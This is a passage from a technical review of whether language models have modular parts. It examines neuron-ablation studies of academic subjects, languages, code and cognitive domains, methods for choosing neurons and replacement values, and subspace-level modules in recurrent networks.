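Armstrong and colleagues compared all three kinds of evidence (activity, probes and damage) in the same models: Qwen2.5-1.5B, Llama-3.2-3B and Mistral-7B, with 939,008 MLP neurons between them. They first divided multiple-choice questions into quantitative subjects, biomedicine, the humanities and social sciences, and elementary science. For every neuron $n$ they measured the average size of its activation, $M_{d,n}$, on questions from each domain $d$, and calculated the domain's share:

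$$\sigma_{d,n}=\frac{M_{d,n}}{\sum_{d'}M_{d',n}}$$

With four domains, a neuron with no preference has a share of 0.25 for each. A neuron counted as selective if its share for one domain was more than 0.60, which makes it more than 4.5 times as active on that domain as on the average of the other three.

No neuron in any of the models met this standard for any subject. Ninety-nine per cent of neurons had a maximum share of at most 0.388, which means they were less than twice as active on their preferred subject as on the others. Yet a linear probe could identify the subject from the activations with more than 85 per cent accuracy, so the information was spread over many small differences in activity.

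The choice of questions may have helped the probe. All the elementary science questions came from two datasets that contributed nothing to the other subjects, so a probe could classify them by their style. Armstrong and colleagues did catch another problem in a pilot. When they included the answer choices, the activations at the last token grouped by the letter the model was about to choose, so they used only the text of the questions.

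They then removed the 2 per cent of neurons with the largest share for each subject and measured the damage beyond the random baseline. Throughout, they left out the most active 0.1 per cent of neurons, because these respond to everything and removing them harms every task. This addresses much the same problem that Hanna and colleagues raised about the localizer.

The resulting damage matrices are not quite flat, though Armstrong and colleagues describe them that way. Assuming the usual 0-to-1 scale for accuracy, removing a subject's neurons lowered accuracy on that subject by an average of 12.1 to 18.1 percentage points, depending on the model, and on other subjects by 3.1 to 7.6 points, which is a noticeable difference. The ratio of the two losses reached 2.4 in one model. Some of the pattern comes from elementary science, because removing its neurons lowered accuracy on every subject.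 The results show no sign of sharply separate machinery for each subject, but some neurons may matter more for one subject than for others.

### Languages and code

The same procedure gave very different results for English, Spanish, Chinese and computer code. For these, Armstrong and colleagues measured how well the models predicted text, using the negative log-likelihood of the correct token. If this rises by 1 nat, the model gives the correct token about a third of its former probability, on a geometric average.

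| | Qwen2.5-1.5B | Llama-3.2-3B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| MLP neurons | 250,880 | 229,376 | 458,752 |
| Share above 0.60 for a subject | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Share above 0.60 for a language or code | 1.14% | 0.65% | 0.84% |
| Average damage to the same language or code (nats) | 1.82 | 2.19 | 3.37 |
| Average damage to the others (nats) | −0.012 | −0.060 | +0.006 |

The largest effect was in Mistral-7B, where removing the Chinese neurons raised the loss on Chinese by 8.58 nats, which divides the probability of the right token by more than 5,000. The loss on English rose by only 0.013 nats. Removing each of the four sets of neurons harmed its own domain and hardly affected the others, which is a double dissociation that the subjects did not show.

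Armstrong and colleagues also report ratios between the two kinds of damage of up to 595 to 1. These ratios are less informative than the damage in nats, because they divide by numbers close to zero and so exaggerate the difference between models. If the average damage to other domains in Mistral-7B had been 0.012 nats instead of 0.006, the ratio would have halved without any meaningful change in the result. In the other two models this average is negative, meaning that they did slightly better on the other domains than after random removal, so a ratio makes little sense.

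They also point out that the sets of neurons for different languages barely overlap, but this follows largely from how they chose the neurons. A neuron's four shares add up to one, so it can't have a very high share for two languages. The sets for subjects hardly overlapped either, and removing those did not cause sharply selective damage.

The 2 per cent of neurons removed for each of four languages add up to about 8 per cent of the network, but only about 1 per cent of neurons exceeded the selectivity threshold of 0.60. Most of the removed neurons were therefore below the threshold, and the damage was still highly selective. So finding no neurons above 0.60 for subjects is weak evidence against subject modules, and the damage matrix is much better evidence.

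The number of neurons that account for most of the damage is also uncertain. Armstrong and colleagues write in one place that 2 per cent of neurons account for about 94 per cent of the maximum damage, and in another that the average is 72 per cent. For Chinese in Mistral-7B, removing 2,293 neurons (half a per cent) caused 6.09 of the 8.58 nats of damage. Damage to English grew most slowly as they removed more neurons, which suggests that English depends on a wider part of the network.

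### What the language neurons might do

Armstrong and colleagues attribute the contrast to the training data. Chinese and English text consist mostly of different tokens, so training on Chinese adjusts neurons that English rarely uses. Biology and physics questions share most of their vocabulary and grammar, so training on either adjusts largely the same neurons. This is plausible, but the two experiments also used different measures. The subject experiment measured accuracy on multiple-choice questions, while the language experiment measured how well the model predicted every token. A fairer comparison would test how well a damaged model predicts running text about biology and about law.

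The neurons might also do something narrower than processing a language. Spanish and Chinese neurons were concentrated in the last layers, where the model prepares its output. A set of neurons that only raises the probability of Chinese characters would look like a Chinese module in this test, because removing it would stop the model from predicting Chinese text even if the model still understood Chinese. *Multilingual Language Models Encode Script Over Linguistic Structure* (2026) makes a similar claim in its title.

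The code neurons also contributed to solving mathematics problems. Armstrong and colleagues tested the damaged models on 150 school mathematics problems written in English. Removing the code neurons lowered accuracy by 16 to 24 percentage points more than removing random neurons did. Removing the English neurons had a large effect only in Llama, where accuracy fell by 13 points. Removing the Chinese neurons lowered accuracy by 10 points in Llama and by almost nothing in the other two models. The researchers attribute this to differences in how much Chinese mathematics the models presumably saw in training.

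So the neurons most active on code apparently perform some step that mathematics also requires. The damage matrix looked cleanly diagonal because it included only English, Spanish, Chinese and code. With a column for mathematics, the row for code would have had a large entry off the diagonal. Whether damage looks selective always depends on which other tasks the experimenter tested.

The damage to each model's own languages also grew with model size, from 1.82 nats in the smallest to 3.37 in the largest. Armstrong and colleagues interpret this as an effect of scale. But the models come from three companies and were trained on different data, so three models aren't enough to separate the effect of size from other differences.

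### Choosing neurons by activity or by effect

Researchers disagree about whether activity is a good way to find language neurons at all. *Language-Specific Neurons* (2024) introduced a widely used method called LAPE, for language activation probability entropy. For each neuron one counts how often its activation is above zero in each language $k$, divides these frequencies by their sum to get $p'_k$, and calculates the entropy:

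$$\text{LAPE}=-\sum_k p'_k\log p'_k$$

Low entropy means that the neuron is active mainly in one or two languages. In an invented example, a neuron active on 60 per cent of Chinese tokens and 3 per cent each of English and Vietnamese tokens has an entropy of 0.37, while a neuron equally active in all three has an entropy of 1.10. The method also requires a minimum frequency of activation, to exclude neurons that are almost never active. *How Programming Concepts and Neurons Are Shared in Code Language Models* (2025) notes that the results depend heavily on such thresholds.

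Le and Li (2026), in *CRANE*, object that a neuron can be more active in one language without being needed for it. Their method works backwards from the model's output, dividing the output score among the neurons that contributed to it. They then look for neurons whose contributions are concentrated in a few large values in one language but not in the others. They removed equal numbers of neurons chosen by each method from LLaMA2-7B and gave it multiple-choice tests in three languages. The table shows the accuracy lost in percentage points, calculated from their scores. Negative numbers are improvements.

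| Neurons removed | English | Chinese | Vietnamese |
|---|---|---|---|
| LAPE, Chinese | −0.1 | 0.6 | −0.6 |
| LAPE, Vietnamese | 0.3 | 0.9 | −1.1 |
| CRANE, Chinese | 2.1 | 1.6 | 3.8 |
| CRANE, Vietnamese | 10.6 | 6.5 | 14.9 |
| Random, as many as for Chinese | 2.0 | 3.1 | 1.2 |
| Random, as many as for Vietnamese | 0.9 | 2.0 | 1.2 |

Removing the LAPE neurons made almost no difference, so on this test Le and Li are right that activity doesn't imply importance. But CRANE's neurons are less selective than Le and Li claim. Removing its Vietnamese neurons hurt English almost as much as Vietnamese, and removing its Chinese neurons hurt Vietnamese more than Chinese.

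Le and Li score each result with the harmonic mean of a precision and a recall. Precision is the loss in the target language divided by that loss plus the largest loss in any other language, and recall is the same target-language loss divided by the original accuracy. CRANE gets 0.47 for Vietnamese and 0.33 for English, where LAPE scores about zero. For Chinese it gets 0.08, below the 0.15 for random neurons, although Le and Li write that CRANE did better than both alternatives in every setting.

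The score also gives credit for general damage. If damaging a set of neurons lowers accuracy equally in all three languages, the set still gets a precision of 0.5. The undamaged model answered only 35 per cent of the Chinese questions and 37 per cent of the Vietnamese ones correctly, and guessing would give about 25 per cent, so there is little room to measure a loss.

Armstrong and colleagues also chose neurons by activity, but they used its average size rather than how often it exceeds zero, and removing those neurons did enormous and selective damage. One likely reason the LAPE results differ is that a model can choose among four answers without producing Chinese text, so it could lose neurons needed for writing Chinese without any effect on its score. The LAPE neurons may well matter for producing a language but not for answering questions in it.

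### A fragile language looks like a module

*When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?* (2026) compared English and Chinese in 17 models, choosing neurons by their activation multiplied by the gradient of the loss, which is the attribution-patching estimate for setting a neuron to zero. In every model, removing the neurons chosen for Chinese harmed Chinese significantly more than English, but removing those chosen for English did not reliably harm English more than Chinese. A different way of choosing the neurons reversed this asymmetry.

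Such an asymmetry could arise simply because one language is easier to disrupt. Let $D(A,B)$ be the damage to language $B$ from removing the neurons of language $A$. The selectivity of each set is

$$\begin{aligned} S_{zh}&=D(zh,zh)-D(zh,en)\\ S_{en}&=D(en,en)-D(en,zh) \end{aligned}$$

If any damage reduces performance on Chinese by an extra amount $c$, this adds $c$ to $S_{zh}$ and subtracts $c$ from $S_{en}$. Chinese then appears to have a module and English appears not to, even if their neurons are equally specialised. The extra amount cancels in the sum $S_{zh}+S_{en}$.

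The sum was significantly positive in all 17 models, so overall, removing a language's neurons harms that language more than the other after accounting for the difference in fragility. But a positive sum does not establish a double dissociation, which requires both terms to be positive on their own.

A multilingual model may depend more on the parameters its languages share than on those specific to one language. In *Computational Lesions in Multilingual Language Models Separate Shared and Language-specific Brain Alignment* (2026), removing parameters important for every language disrupted the whole model, while removing those important for a single language had smaller, more selective effects. The researchers also used the models' activations to predict brain activity in people listening to or reading their own language. Removing English or French parameters impaired the predictions for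 English and French speakers more than for Chinese speakers, so the languages seem to be only partly separate.

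## What ablation shows about separate machinery

Modules may be easier to find by comparing kinds of task that engage different networks in the human brain than by comparing academic subjects. Han and colleagues compared such tasks and concluded that large language models are modular in much the same way as the brain. Hanna and colleagues had earlier found much less separation in smaller models.

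### Forty-six tasks in six models

Han and colleagues collected 46 tasks in four domains. Eight language tasks test word forms, grammar and word categories. Twenty formal reasoning tasks cover arithmetic, logic and short pieces of code. Nine tasks cover physical questions, such as whether an object floats or sinks, and nine cover social questions about what someone feels or wants, or whether an action is acceptable. The researchers assigned tasks to domains based on what neuroscientists know about each brain network, but many of the tasks have not been checked against brain activity.

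The study covered six models with 24 to 123 billion parameters, from the Mistral, Qwen, OLMo and Llama families. Attribution patching gave every MLP neuron a score for each task, and the top 0.1 per cent (1,311 to 2,523 neurons, depending on the model) became that task's set. The overlap between two sets, measured as shared neurons divided by all neurons in either set, averaged 12.9 per cent for tasks in the same domain and 3.0 per cent for tasks in different domains.

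They then removed each task's set of neurons while the model worked on a different task. To remove a neuron, they gave it the activation it would have had on the other version of the question. Accuracy fell by an average of 25.9 percentage points when both tasks came from the same domain, and by 2.5 points when they did not.

| Domain | Overlap within domain (%) | Overlap with other domains (%) | Loss on same domain (points) | Loss on other domains (points) | Loss when other domains' neurons are removed (points) |
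|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Formal | 14.2 | 3.1 | 32.0 | 3.0 | 1.9 |
| Language | 9.9 | 1.0 | 20.4 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Physical | 12.7 | 4.7 | 16.0 | 4.1 | 4.2 |
| Social | 8.6 | 3.0 | 7.9 | 2.0 | 3.7 |

For social reasoning, the difference in damage was not statistically significant in either direction (p = 0.074 and 0.146), so the case for a social module is weak. Formal reasoning also dominates the overall average, because its 20 tasks supply 380 of the 580 same-domain pairs. If all four domains count equally, the loss is still eight times as large within a domain (19.1 points) as across domains (2.4 points).

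A clustering algorithm grouped the tasks by how much their neurons overlapped, without using the domain labels. Its groups matched the four domains with an adjusted Rand index of 0.78, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The researchers had set the number of groups to four, so the result supports where they drew the boundaries between domains but not the number of domains.

Two tasks in the same domain typically share only a minority of their top neurons. An overlap of 12.9 per cent means that two equally large sets have about 23 per cent of their neurons in common, compared with 6 per cent for tasks from different domains and 0.1 per cent for random sets. This looks more like a set of partly overlapping circuits than a single part that does all physical reasoning.

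### What minimal pairs cancel

Attribution patching compares a neuron's activations on two versions of a question, so a neuron with the same activation on both gets a score of zero, however much the model's answer depends on it. With 86 + 15 and 86 + 16, this excludes any neuron that responds to the plus sign or the instructions in the same way both times. The supplementary experiments don't test these neurons either, because they also remove only neurons that attribution patching selected.

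Removing the language neurons that Han and colleagues found lowered accuracy in other domains by less than half a point, although many of those tasks, such as inferring how Ali feels after losing a competition, require understanding ordinary English. These neurons therefore can't be the ones the model needs to process sentences. They more likely help to choose between word forms, since five of the eight language tasks depend on distinguishing singular from plural.

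The scores also cover only the last token of the prompt, just before the answer. They leave out what a neuron contributes at earlier tokens, even if an attention head later carries the result forward. The study doesn't score attention heads, so it can't show whether the four domains share them.

Cancellation could also have distorted the ablations. Suppose a neuron is in the addition set because it responds to 15 but not to 16. On a question about emotions, its activation may be the same for both versions. Swapping in the other version's value then changes nothing, even if the neuron matters for emotions, so the ablation understates the damage to other domains. But when the researchers set the neurons to zero or to their average in Qwen2.5-32B, removing any domain's neurons still lowered performance in other domains by only 0.6 or 0.7 points. Cancellation therefore doesn't explain the small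 damage from removing the selected neurons, at least in that model.

### The choice of replacement value

Besides setting an activation to zero or its average, an experimenter can replace it with its value on another input (resampling). That input can be a random text or, as in the main experiment by Han and colleagues, a matched version of the same question. A fourth method, peak ablation, uses the neuron's most common value. Pochinkov, Pasero and Shibayama introduced it in *Investigating Neuron Ablation in Attention Heads* because they hypothesized that this value is a resting level, which the activation leaves when the input contains something relevant.

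These methods can lead to different conclusions about the same neuron. The table shows invented activations for three neurons in a model computing 86 + 15.

| Neuron | Normal value | Zero | Mean | Peak | Value on 86 + 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Responds to addition | 4.0 | 0 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 4.0 |
| Responds to 15 but not 16 | 3.0 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.1 | −1.0 |
| Nearly constant on all text | 6.0 | 0 | 6.0 | 6.0 | 6.0 |

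Replacing the addition neuron's activation with its value from 86 + 16 does not change it, so the neuron looks unimportant. Zeroing the constant neuron may disrupt every task, because later layers have always received its output. The other three methods do not change that neuron. For the neuron that responds to 15, using the value from 86 + 16 removes information and also pushes the model towards the wrong answer.

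Pochinkov and colleagues measured how much the choice of replacement value matters by ablating randomly chosen activations inside attention heads. These activations, which they call neurons, are the entries of the short vector that a head forms before $W_O$ expands it. Mistral-7B normally predicted 60 per cent of next tokens correctly. When the researchers replaced half of these activations, accuracy fell to 51 per cent with peak values, 50 per cent with means, 48 per cent with zeros, and only 18 to 27 per cent with values from random or generated text.

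Peak ablation didn't always do the least harm. In an image model, peak, mean and zero ablation did not differ significantly. In RoBERTa, a model that fills in missing words, zero ablation did less harm than peak ablation when 90 per cent of the activations were ablated. The experiment chose activations at random, so it measured general damage rather than selectivity. Its results still mean that findings from different studies aren't comparable if one used zeros and the other used resampled values.

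The choice also affects the results for the four domains. This table gives the losses in Qwen2.5-32B, in percentage points, for tasks in the same domain and then for tasks in other domains:

| Domain | Other version's value | Mean | Zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 19.6 / 0.4 | 6.2 / 0.6 | 8.5 / 0.7 |
| Formal | 32.9 / 2.7 | 8.0 / 0.6 | 6.2 / 0.7 |
| Physical | 14.9 / 3.6 | 1.8 / 0.6 | 3.7 / 0.6 |
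| Social | 5.6 / 1.5 | 1.9 / 0.6 | 1.5 / 0.6 |

The damage is selective with all three methods, but it is much smaller when the replacement values don't mislead the model. A model that loses 3.7 points on physical questions can still answer most of those it could before. The neurons therefore contribute more to their own domain than to others, but these results don't show that most of the model's physical reasoning depends on them. Self-repair may hide part of the damage, and a set of 0.1 per cent of the neurons may be only a small piece of a larger module.

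Removing larger sets of neurons caused more damage, but the damage was less selective. With the other version's values in the same model, removing 0.05 per cent of neurons lowered performance by 15.0 points within the domain and 1.2 elsewhere. Removing 5 per cent lowered it by 43.0 and 16.6 points, so the ratio of damage within the domain to damage elsewhere fell from about 13 to 2.6. If a domain had a large module with a sharp boundary, removing more of it should at first have increased the damage within that domain with little effect on the others.

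Han and colleagues also zeroed 5 per cent of the neurons while Qwen2.5-32B explained how heat changes a rubber band. Without the language neurons, the explanation was physically correct but contained grammatical mistakes, while without the physical reasoning neurons it was grammatical but its conclusions were wrong. This example shows both kinds of damage in free text, but it covers only one question.

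### Similar tasks and similar prompts

Some tasks in the same domain are nearly identical, which could raise the averages. Eight of the formal tasks differ only in the operation, whether there are two or three numbers, and whether the numbers are written as digits or words. A ninth is to solve a simple equation.

These nine tasks alone can't explain the formal result. Even if removing any one arithmetic task's neurons had lowered the score on every other arithmetic task by 100 points, the remaining pairs of formal tasks would still have lost 16 points on average, more than five times the loss in other domains.

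The physical result is less secure. Seven of the nine physical tasks share a template of two solved examples followed by a new case. These seven make up 42 of the 72 pairs, and an average loss of 27 points across those pairs would account for the whole effect. Three social tasks also use two solved examples, which might help explain why physical tasks share more neurons with other domains than any other group does. An analysis with only one task from each family would test this, but Han and colleagues don't report one.

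The tasks were also clustered by their prompts to test whether similar wording could produce the four groups. These clusters matched the domains less well, with an adjusted Rand index between 0.04 and 0.39, depending on the similarity measure. The best match came from sentence embeddings, vectors that represent a sentence's meaning. Two tasks from the same domain also shared more neurons than the similarity of their prompts predicted. This extra overlap was smallest after accounting for sentence embeddings, so meaning probably explains some of the grouping but not all.

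These checks compare whole prompts, but attribution patching results depend on the answers and on what differs between the two versions of a prompt. Tasks with numerical answers could share neurons that raise the logits of numbers, even if the model calculates those answers in different ways. Comparing the answers and the changed words would be a more direct control.

A comparison with GPT-2 Small tests whether the tasks themselves could produce the pattern in any model. GPT-2 answered both versions correctly for 77 per cent of the language pairs, but for only 3 to 9 per cent of the reasoning pairs, where chance is 25 per cent. It tended to give the same answer to both versions. Its overlap was 2.7 times as high within domains as across them, compared with 3.5 to 5.9 times in the large models. Without the language tasks, GPT-2's ratio fell to 1.6 (p = 0.05).

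Han and colleagues conclude that the modular pattern depends on a model being able to solve the tasks. GPT-2's effect was about half as large as the weakest effect in the large models (a standardised difference of 0.37 compared with 0.68), not an order of magnitude weaker, as they claim. The GPT-2 result also doesn't settle whether shared neurons reflect similar meanings or similar reasoning, because attribution patching has little to trace if a model hardly distinguishes the two versions.

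### Circuits for language tasks

The circuits that Hanna and colleagues found for the form and the use of language overlapped little, even within each group. The circuits for two use tasks typically had an overlap of only 0.11, no more than those for a form task and a use task. Only the circuits for closely related tasks overlapped much more. Those for naming a country's capital and naming a capital's country had an overlap of 0.43, and those for three tasks that require keeping track of people or objects had an average overlap of 0.27.

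Use tasks also require reading sentences, but this can't be the main reason the groups overlap. The researchers added two tasks without ordinary language (simple sums and repeating the last of four random tokens), and the circuits for these tasks still overlapped with those for the form tasks by 0.09 on average.

Every circuit included every MLP layer, and nearly all the connections common to all circuits ran from one MLP layer to another. Leaving out these connections shrank the circuits by at least half but reduced the typical overlap only from 0.11 to 0.10. Two circuits can include the same layer but use different neurons in it, so the overlap of neurons, which Han and colleagues measured, is more informative. A finer analysis by Hanna and colleagues doesn't measure this overlap, because they use "neurons" to mean the coordinates of each component's output.

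They scored how well a circuit for one task performs another by

$$F = \frac{m_C - m_\emptyset}{m - m_\emptyset}$$

where $m$ is the whole model's performance on the new task, $m_C$ the circuit's, and $m_\emptyset$ the performance when every part receives activations from a different input. The median was 0.11 between form tasks and 0.14 between use tasks, but only 0.01 and 0.05 between the groups. Clustering by these scores put all the form tasks together, apart from the use tasks.

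A score of 0.11 is still low, as a circuit for one form task typically recovers only about a ninth of the model's performance on another. But it doesn't prove that the tasks use separate machinery. If a task needs 100 connections and another task's circuit contains 90 of them, the model may fail at the task without the other 10. Removal can instead overstate how much two tasks share, because losing a few vital shared neurons can ruin both tasks even if they otherwise use different ones. The large losses within domains could come from a small shared part.

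The two studies found similar overlap among language tasks, 0.15 for connections and 0.10 for neurons. Their results differ more for the overlap between language tasks and other tasks, which was 0.11 for connections and 0.01 for neurons. Counting whole MLP layers probably raises the 0.11 figure. Model size could also contribute to the difference, since Hanna and colleagues used models of 2 to 8 billion parameters.

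### An early attempt to remove coding

In 2023, a researcher tried to delete the ability to write code from Meta's OPT and Galactica models while keeping their ability to predict other text. The researcher compared how often each MLP neuron was active on code and on the Pile, a large mixed collection of text, then deleted the neurons with the highest activity on code relative to the Pile. Other parts of the model often took over after a deletion, so the researcher measured activity again and repeated the process. The researcher also tested the reverse by deleting the neurons that were relatively more active on general text.

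The researcher then plotted accuracy on code against accuracy on the Pile as the deletions continued. A separability score of 0 per cent means both fell together, and 100 per cent means one was lost entirely before the other fell. Larger models scored about 65 to 75 per cent and smaller ones about 45 to 65. Separating Python from other code was harder, with scores of 20 to 35 per cent in larger models and 0 to 20 in smaller ones. The Pile itself contains some code, so the first comparison may understate how well the two abilities separate.

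Deleting MLP neurons separated code from text better than deleting parts of the attention layers. The researcher tentatively concluded that MLP layers are more task-specific and attention heads more general, especially in early layers. But part of the difference may come from the scoring, because an MLP neuron is clearly off when its activation is zero or below, while a head's output has no such threshold. The experiment also did not cover what determines which words a head attends to.

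Hanna and colleagues seem to have found the reverse, because every task used all the MLP layers but only some of the heads. Both results can be right if tasks share the MLP layers but many neurons inside those layers are specialised. To compare heads and neurons fairly, an experimenter would have to score both by their effect on the same tasks and remove groups of similar total importance.

### Double dissociations without modules

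Double dissociations rule out the explanation that one task is more fragile than the other, but other explanations that don't involve modules remain possible. In 1995, the cognitive scientist David Plaut examined a small neural network that he and Tim Shallice had built to read words aloud through their meanings. The network had no separate parts for concrete words such as "table" and abstract words such as "truth".

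In Plaut's network, damage to the connections from spelling to meaning harmed abstract words more, while severe damage to the connections that corrected an imprecise meaning harmed concrete words more. The network represented concrete words with more features of meaning, so it relied more on this correction for them. The two sets of connections handled different steps in reading rather than different kinds of word, so an experimenter who inferred a module for concrete words would have been wrong. Plaut also found that random lesions of the same size in the same place could have quite different effects, so a single case could mislead.

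In the same year, John Bullinaria and Nick Chater replied that chance double dissociations occur mostly in small networks, where a few units can matter a great deal. In larger networks, they tend to average out. Max Coltheart and Martin Davies later argued that critics were asking too much of the method. They held that a double dissociation can't prove that modules exist, but that modules may still be the best explanation of it.

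The argument from size works for random damage, but researchers don't choose a language model's neurons at random. Let $a_n$ and $b_n$ be neuron $n$'s contributions to tasks A and B, measured in standard deviations from the average neuron. If they follow a normal distribution with correlation $\rho$, the top 0.1 per cent of neurons for task A have average contributions of

$$\bar a \approx 3.4, \qquad \bar b \approx 3.4\,\rho$$

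If $\rho = 0$ and the damage from removing neurons is additive, removing the top neurons for A harms A severely and B no more than random removal would. Removing the top neurons for B does the reverse. This is a clean double dissociation, even though contributions vary smoothly and almost every neuron contributes something to both tasks.

Han and colleagues avoid part of this problem by always testing a set of neurons on a different task from the one they used to choose it. In this simple model, removing the set harms the second task only if the same neurons tend to matter for both. Their results therefore reflect a real property of the domains, but they don't require a sharp boundary. Correlations of 0.5 within a domain and 0.05 across domains would be enough to produce a tenfold difference in damage. A set of neurons could meet the removal definition of a functional module even if nothing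 in the network clearly separated it from the other neurons.

Some ablation studies don't test for a dissociation. *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries* (2026) zeroed the 10 per cent of neurons ranked highest for a domain, which harmed that domain's tasks much more than zeroing the same number of low-ranked neurons. But it tested each damaged model only on the matching domain's tasks, so the high-ranked neurons might have been just as important for other tasks.

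### Why academic subjects gave a different answer

Armstrong and colleagues found no sharply separate neurons for academic subjects, but almost everything about their experiment differed from the one on cognitive domains.

| | Armstrong and colleagues | Han and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Domains | Four groups of academic subjects | Language, formal, physical and social tasks |
| Parameters | 1.5 to 7 billion | 24 to 123 billion |
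| Neurons chosen by | Average activity on the question | Estimated effect on the answer |
| Neurons removed | 2% | 0.1% |
| Replacement value | Zero | Value on the other version |

The replacement value can't explain the whole conflict. Zeroing the neurons in Qwen2.5-32B still caused 2.5 to 12 times as much damage within a domain as outside it. For academic subjects, the ratio was at most 2.4.

The number of neurons removed may matter more. In Qwen2.5-32B, the ratio for cognitive domains fell from 9.0 to 4.7 when the removed set grew from 0.1 to 1 per cent, and to 2.6 at 5 per cent. Armstrong and colleagues tried several set sizes, from 0.5 to 20 per cent, and write that the damage to subjects never differed from the damage caused by random removal. But this is hard to reconcile with the 12 to 18 points of extra damage they report at 2 per cent.

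Neither study reports results for cognitive domains in models larger than GPT-2 but smaller than 24 billion parameters. Among the six large models, selectivity did not consistently rise or fall with size. The ratio of damage was 6.1 in the smallest model and 8.5 in the largest, but it was highest in the two models with 32 billion parameters, at 11.4 and 12.3.

The selection rule is a plausible cause, because a neuron can be equally active on biology and law but affect the answer only in biology. Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge that gradient-based methods might find neurons that theirs missed. The domains probably matter too, since exam questions in biology and law require many of the same steps, while the minimal pairs were designed to isolate narrower operations.

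A crossed experiment would vary these factors separately. The Qwen2.5 family is a good choice, since one study used its 1.5-billion-parameter model and the other its 32-billion one. An experimenter could give both models both sets of tasks, choose neurons by activity or by attribution, remove 0.1 or 2 per cent, and use either replacement value, in every combination, for a total of 32 conditions. The subject questions would need new minimal pairs, such as two biology questions that differ in one detail and have different answers. The comparison of sizes should include only tasks that both models can do.

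If damage was still unselective for subjects when neurons were chosen by attribution, and still selective for the cognitive domains when neurons were chosen by activity, the choice of domains would explain most of the conflict. If both sets of tasks showed selective damage only when neurons were chosen by attribution, the selection rule would explain it. If selective damage appeared only in the 32-billion-parameter model, that would suggest model size was the cause.

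## Modules made of directions or weights instead of neurons

Ablating neurons causes selective damage for languages and some cognitive domains, but the damage is much less selective for academic subjects. Neurons may be the wrong parts to remove, because two functions can share all their neurons and still use different directions of the residual stream or depend on different pieces of the same weight matrix. Some researchers have therefore looked for modules among directions and weights.

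### Why testing single coordinates can miss a module

The stream's coordinates have no special role, because a rotation $R$ of the whole stream can leave the model's behaviour unchanged. One can replace every stream $x$ by $xR$ and every reading matrix $W$ by $R^\top W$, and each component still receives the same input:

$$(xR)(R^\top W) = xW$$

The writing matrices need a matching change. Zeroing the thirteenth coordinate would then do different damage after each rotation.

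Suppose two modules use a stream with only two dimensions. Module A writes an amount $a$ along $(1,1)/\sqrt2$, and module B writes an amount $b$ along $(1,-1)/\sqrt2$. The stream's coordinates are then $(a+b)/\sqrt2$ and $(a-b)/\sqrt2$. If an experimenter zeroes the first coordinate, a component that reads A's direction receives $(a-b)/2$, and one that reads B's direction receives $(b-a)/2$. Each task loses half its signal and picks up half of the other's with the sign flipped, so the damage looks unselective. Removing A's direction instead would eliminate $a$ and leave $b$ unchanged.

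Zeroing 1 per cent of the coordinates in a 4,096-dimensional stream removes, on average, about 1 per cent of the squared length of a randomly oriented vector, so it slightly weakens every module whose subspace is randomly oriented without disabling any of them.

The few very large coordinates in real streams are an exception. One likely cause is that common training methods such as Adam scale each weight's update separately.

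### Three levels of separation

Saha and colleagues turn the choice of level into something one can test. They take a network's activation vector $h$ at one layer, multiply it by a square matrix $Q$, and divide the result into three blocks:

$$z = Qh = [\,z_A,\; z_B,\; z_{\text{res}}\,]$$

The first two blocks are meant to serve functions A and B, and the third keeps everything else. How much freedom $Q$ has defines the level:

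- **Disjoint units.** $Q$ only reorders the units, so each function needs units of its own.
- **Rotated subspaces.** $Q$ can be any rotation ($Q^\top Q = I$), so the functions can share units but need perpendicular subspaces.
- **Subspaces under a bounded linear map.** $Q$ can be any invertible matrix whose condition number, the ratio of its largest stretch to its smallest, stays below a limit. The subspaces no longer have to be perpendicular.

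Each level includes the one before it. The last two differ when, for example, two functions write along directions 60 degrees apart. Projecting out the first direction also removes a quarter of the squared length of what the second function wrote. If a linear map first makes the two directions perpendicular, zeroing the coordinate along the first one and mapping back removes the first function's contribution and leaves the second's intact.

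For networks trained on explicit tasks, the researchers learn $Q$ together with two linear readouts, $f_A$ and $f_B$, by minimising

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{task}}\big(f_A(z_A), y^A\big) + \mathcal{L}_{\text{task}}\big(f_B(z_B), y^B\big) + \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{reg}}$$

where $y^A$ and $y^B$ are the right answers and the last term keeps $Q$ within its level. This rewards each block for containing enough information to do its task. To find out whether the network uses that information, they zero one block at every time step, multiply by $Q^{-1}$ to return to the original units, and let the network continue on new trials.

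They summarise the damage in a double dissociation index:

$$\text{DDI} = \max\big(\min(\Delta_A^{\text{sel}}, \Delta_B^{\text{sel}}) - \max(\Delta_A^{\text{col}}, \Delta_B^{\text{col}}),\; 0\big)$$

Here $\Delta^{\text{sel}}$ is the accuracy a task loses when its own block is zeroed, and $\Delta^{\text{col}}$ is the accuracy it loses when the other task's block is zeroed. The index uses the smaller $\Delta^{\text{sel}}$ and the larger $\Delta^{\text{col}}$ of the two tasks, so a large effect on one task can't make up for a missing effect on the other.

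### Recurrent networks

The ablation experiments used small recurrent networks, not transformers. These networks update a single vector of 256 units at each step. One kind learned 11 tasks from cognitive neuroscience. In the "Anti" task, for example, the network has to respond in the direction opposite to a stimulus, and in "DM1" it has to report the stronger of two stimuli.

Some of these networks used softplus, a smooth function that is close to zero for negative inputs, and others used tanh, which maps every input to a value between −1 and 1. In the softplus network, 74 per cent of units varied at least three times as much in one of the two tasks as in the other, compared with only 30 per cent in the tanh network. Earlier researchers had concluded from such differences that tanh networks lack modules.

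A second kind of network saw noisy motion and noisy colour at the same time, and a context signal told it which to report. These are the indices for both kinds:

| Level | Anti and DM1, softplus | Anti and DM1, tanh | Motion and colour, tanh |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disjoint units | 0.59 | 0.00 | about 0 |
| Rotated subspaces | 0.73 | 0.37 | about 0 |
| Bounded linear map | 0.70 | 0.47 | 0.28 |

In the tanh network trained on 11 tasks, a more thorough search for disjoint units raised the index only to 0.08. The two tasks depend on different parts of the network's activity, but these parts are directions shared by many units.

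The motion and colour networks normally got 87 per cent of trials right. Zeroing the motion subspace lowered accuracy to 51 per cent on motion and 84 per cent on colour. Zeroing the colour subspace lowered it to 56 per cent on colour and 85 per cent on motion. The smaller intended loss is about 31 points and the larger unintended loss about 4, so the index is roughly 0.28. Zeroing the residual block lowered accuracy on both tasks to 72 per cent, so the tasks also depend on something outside their own subspaces.

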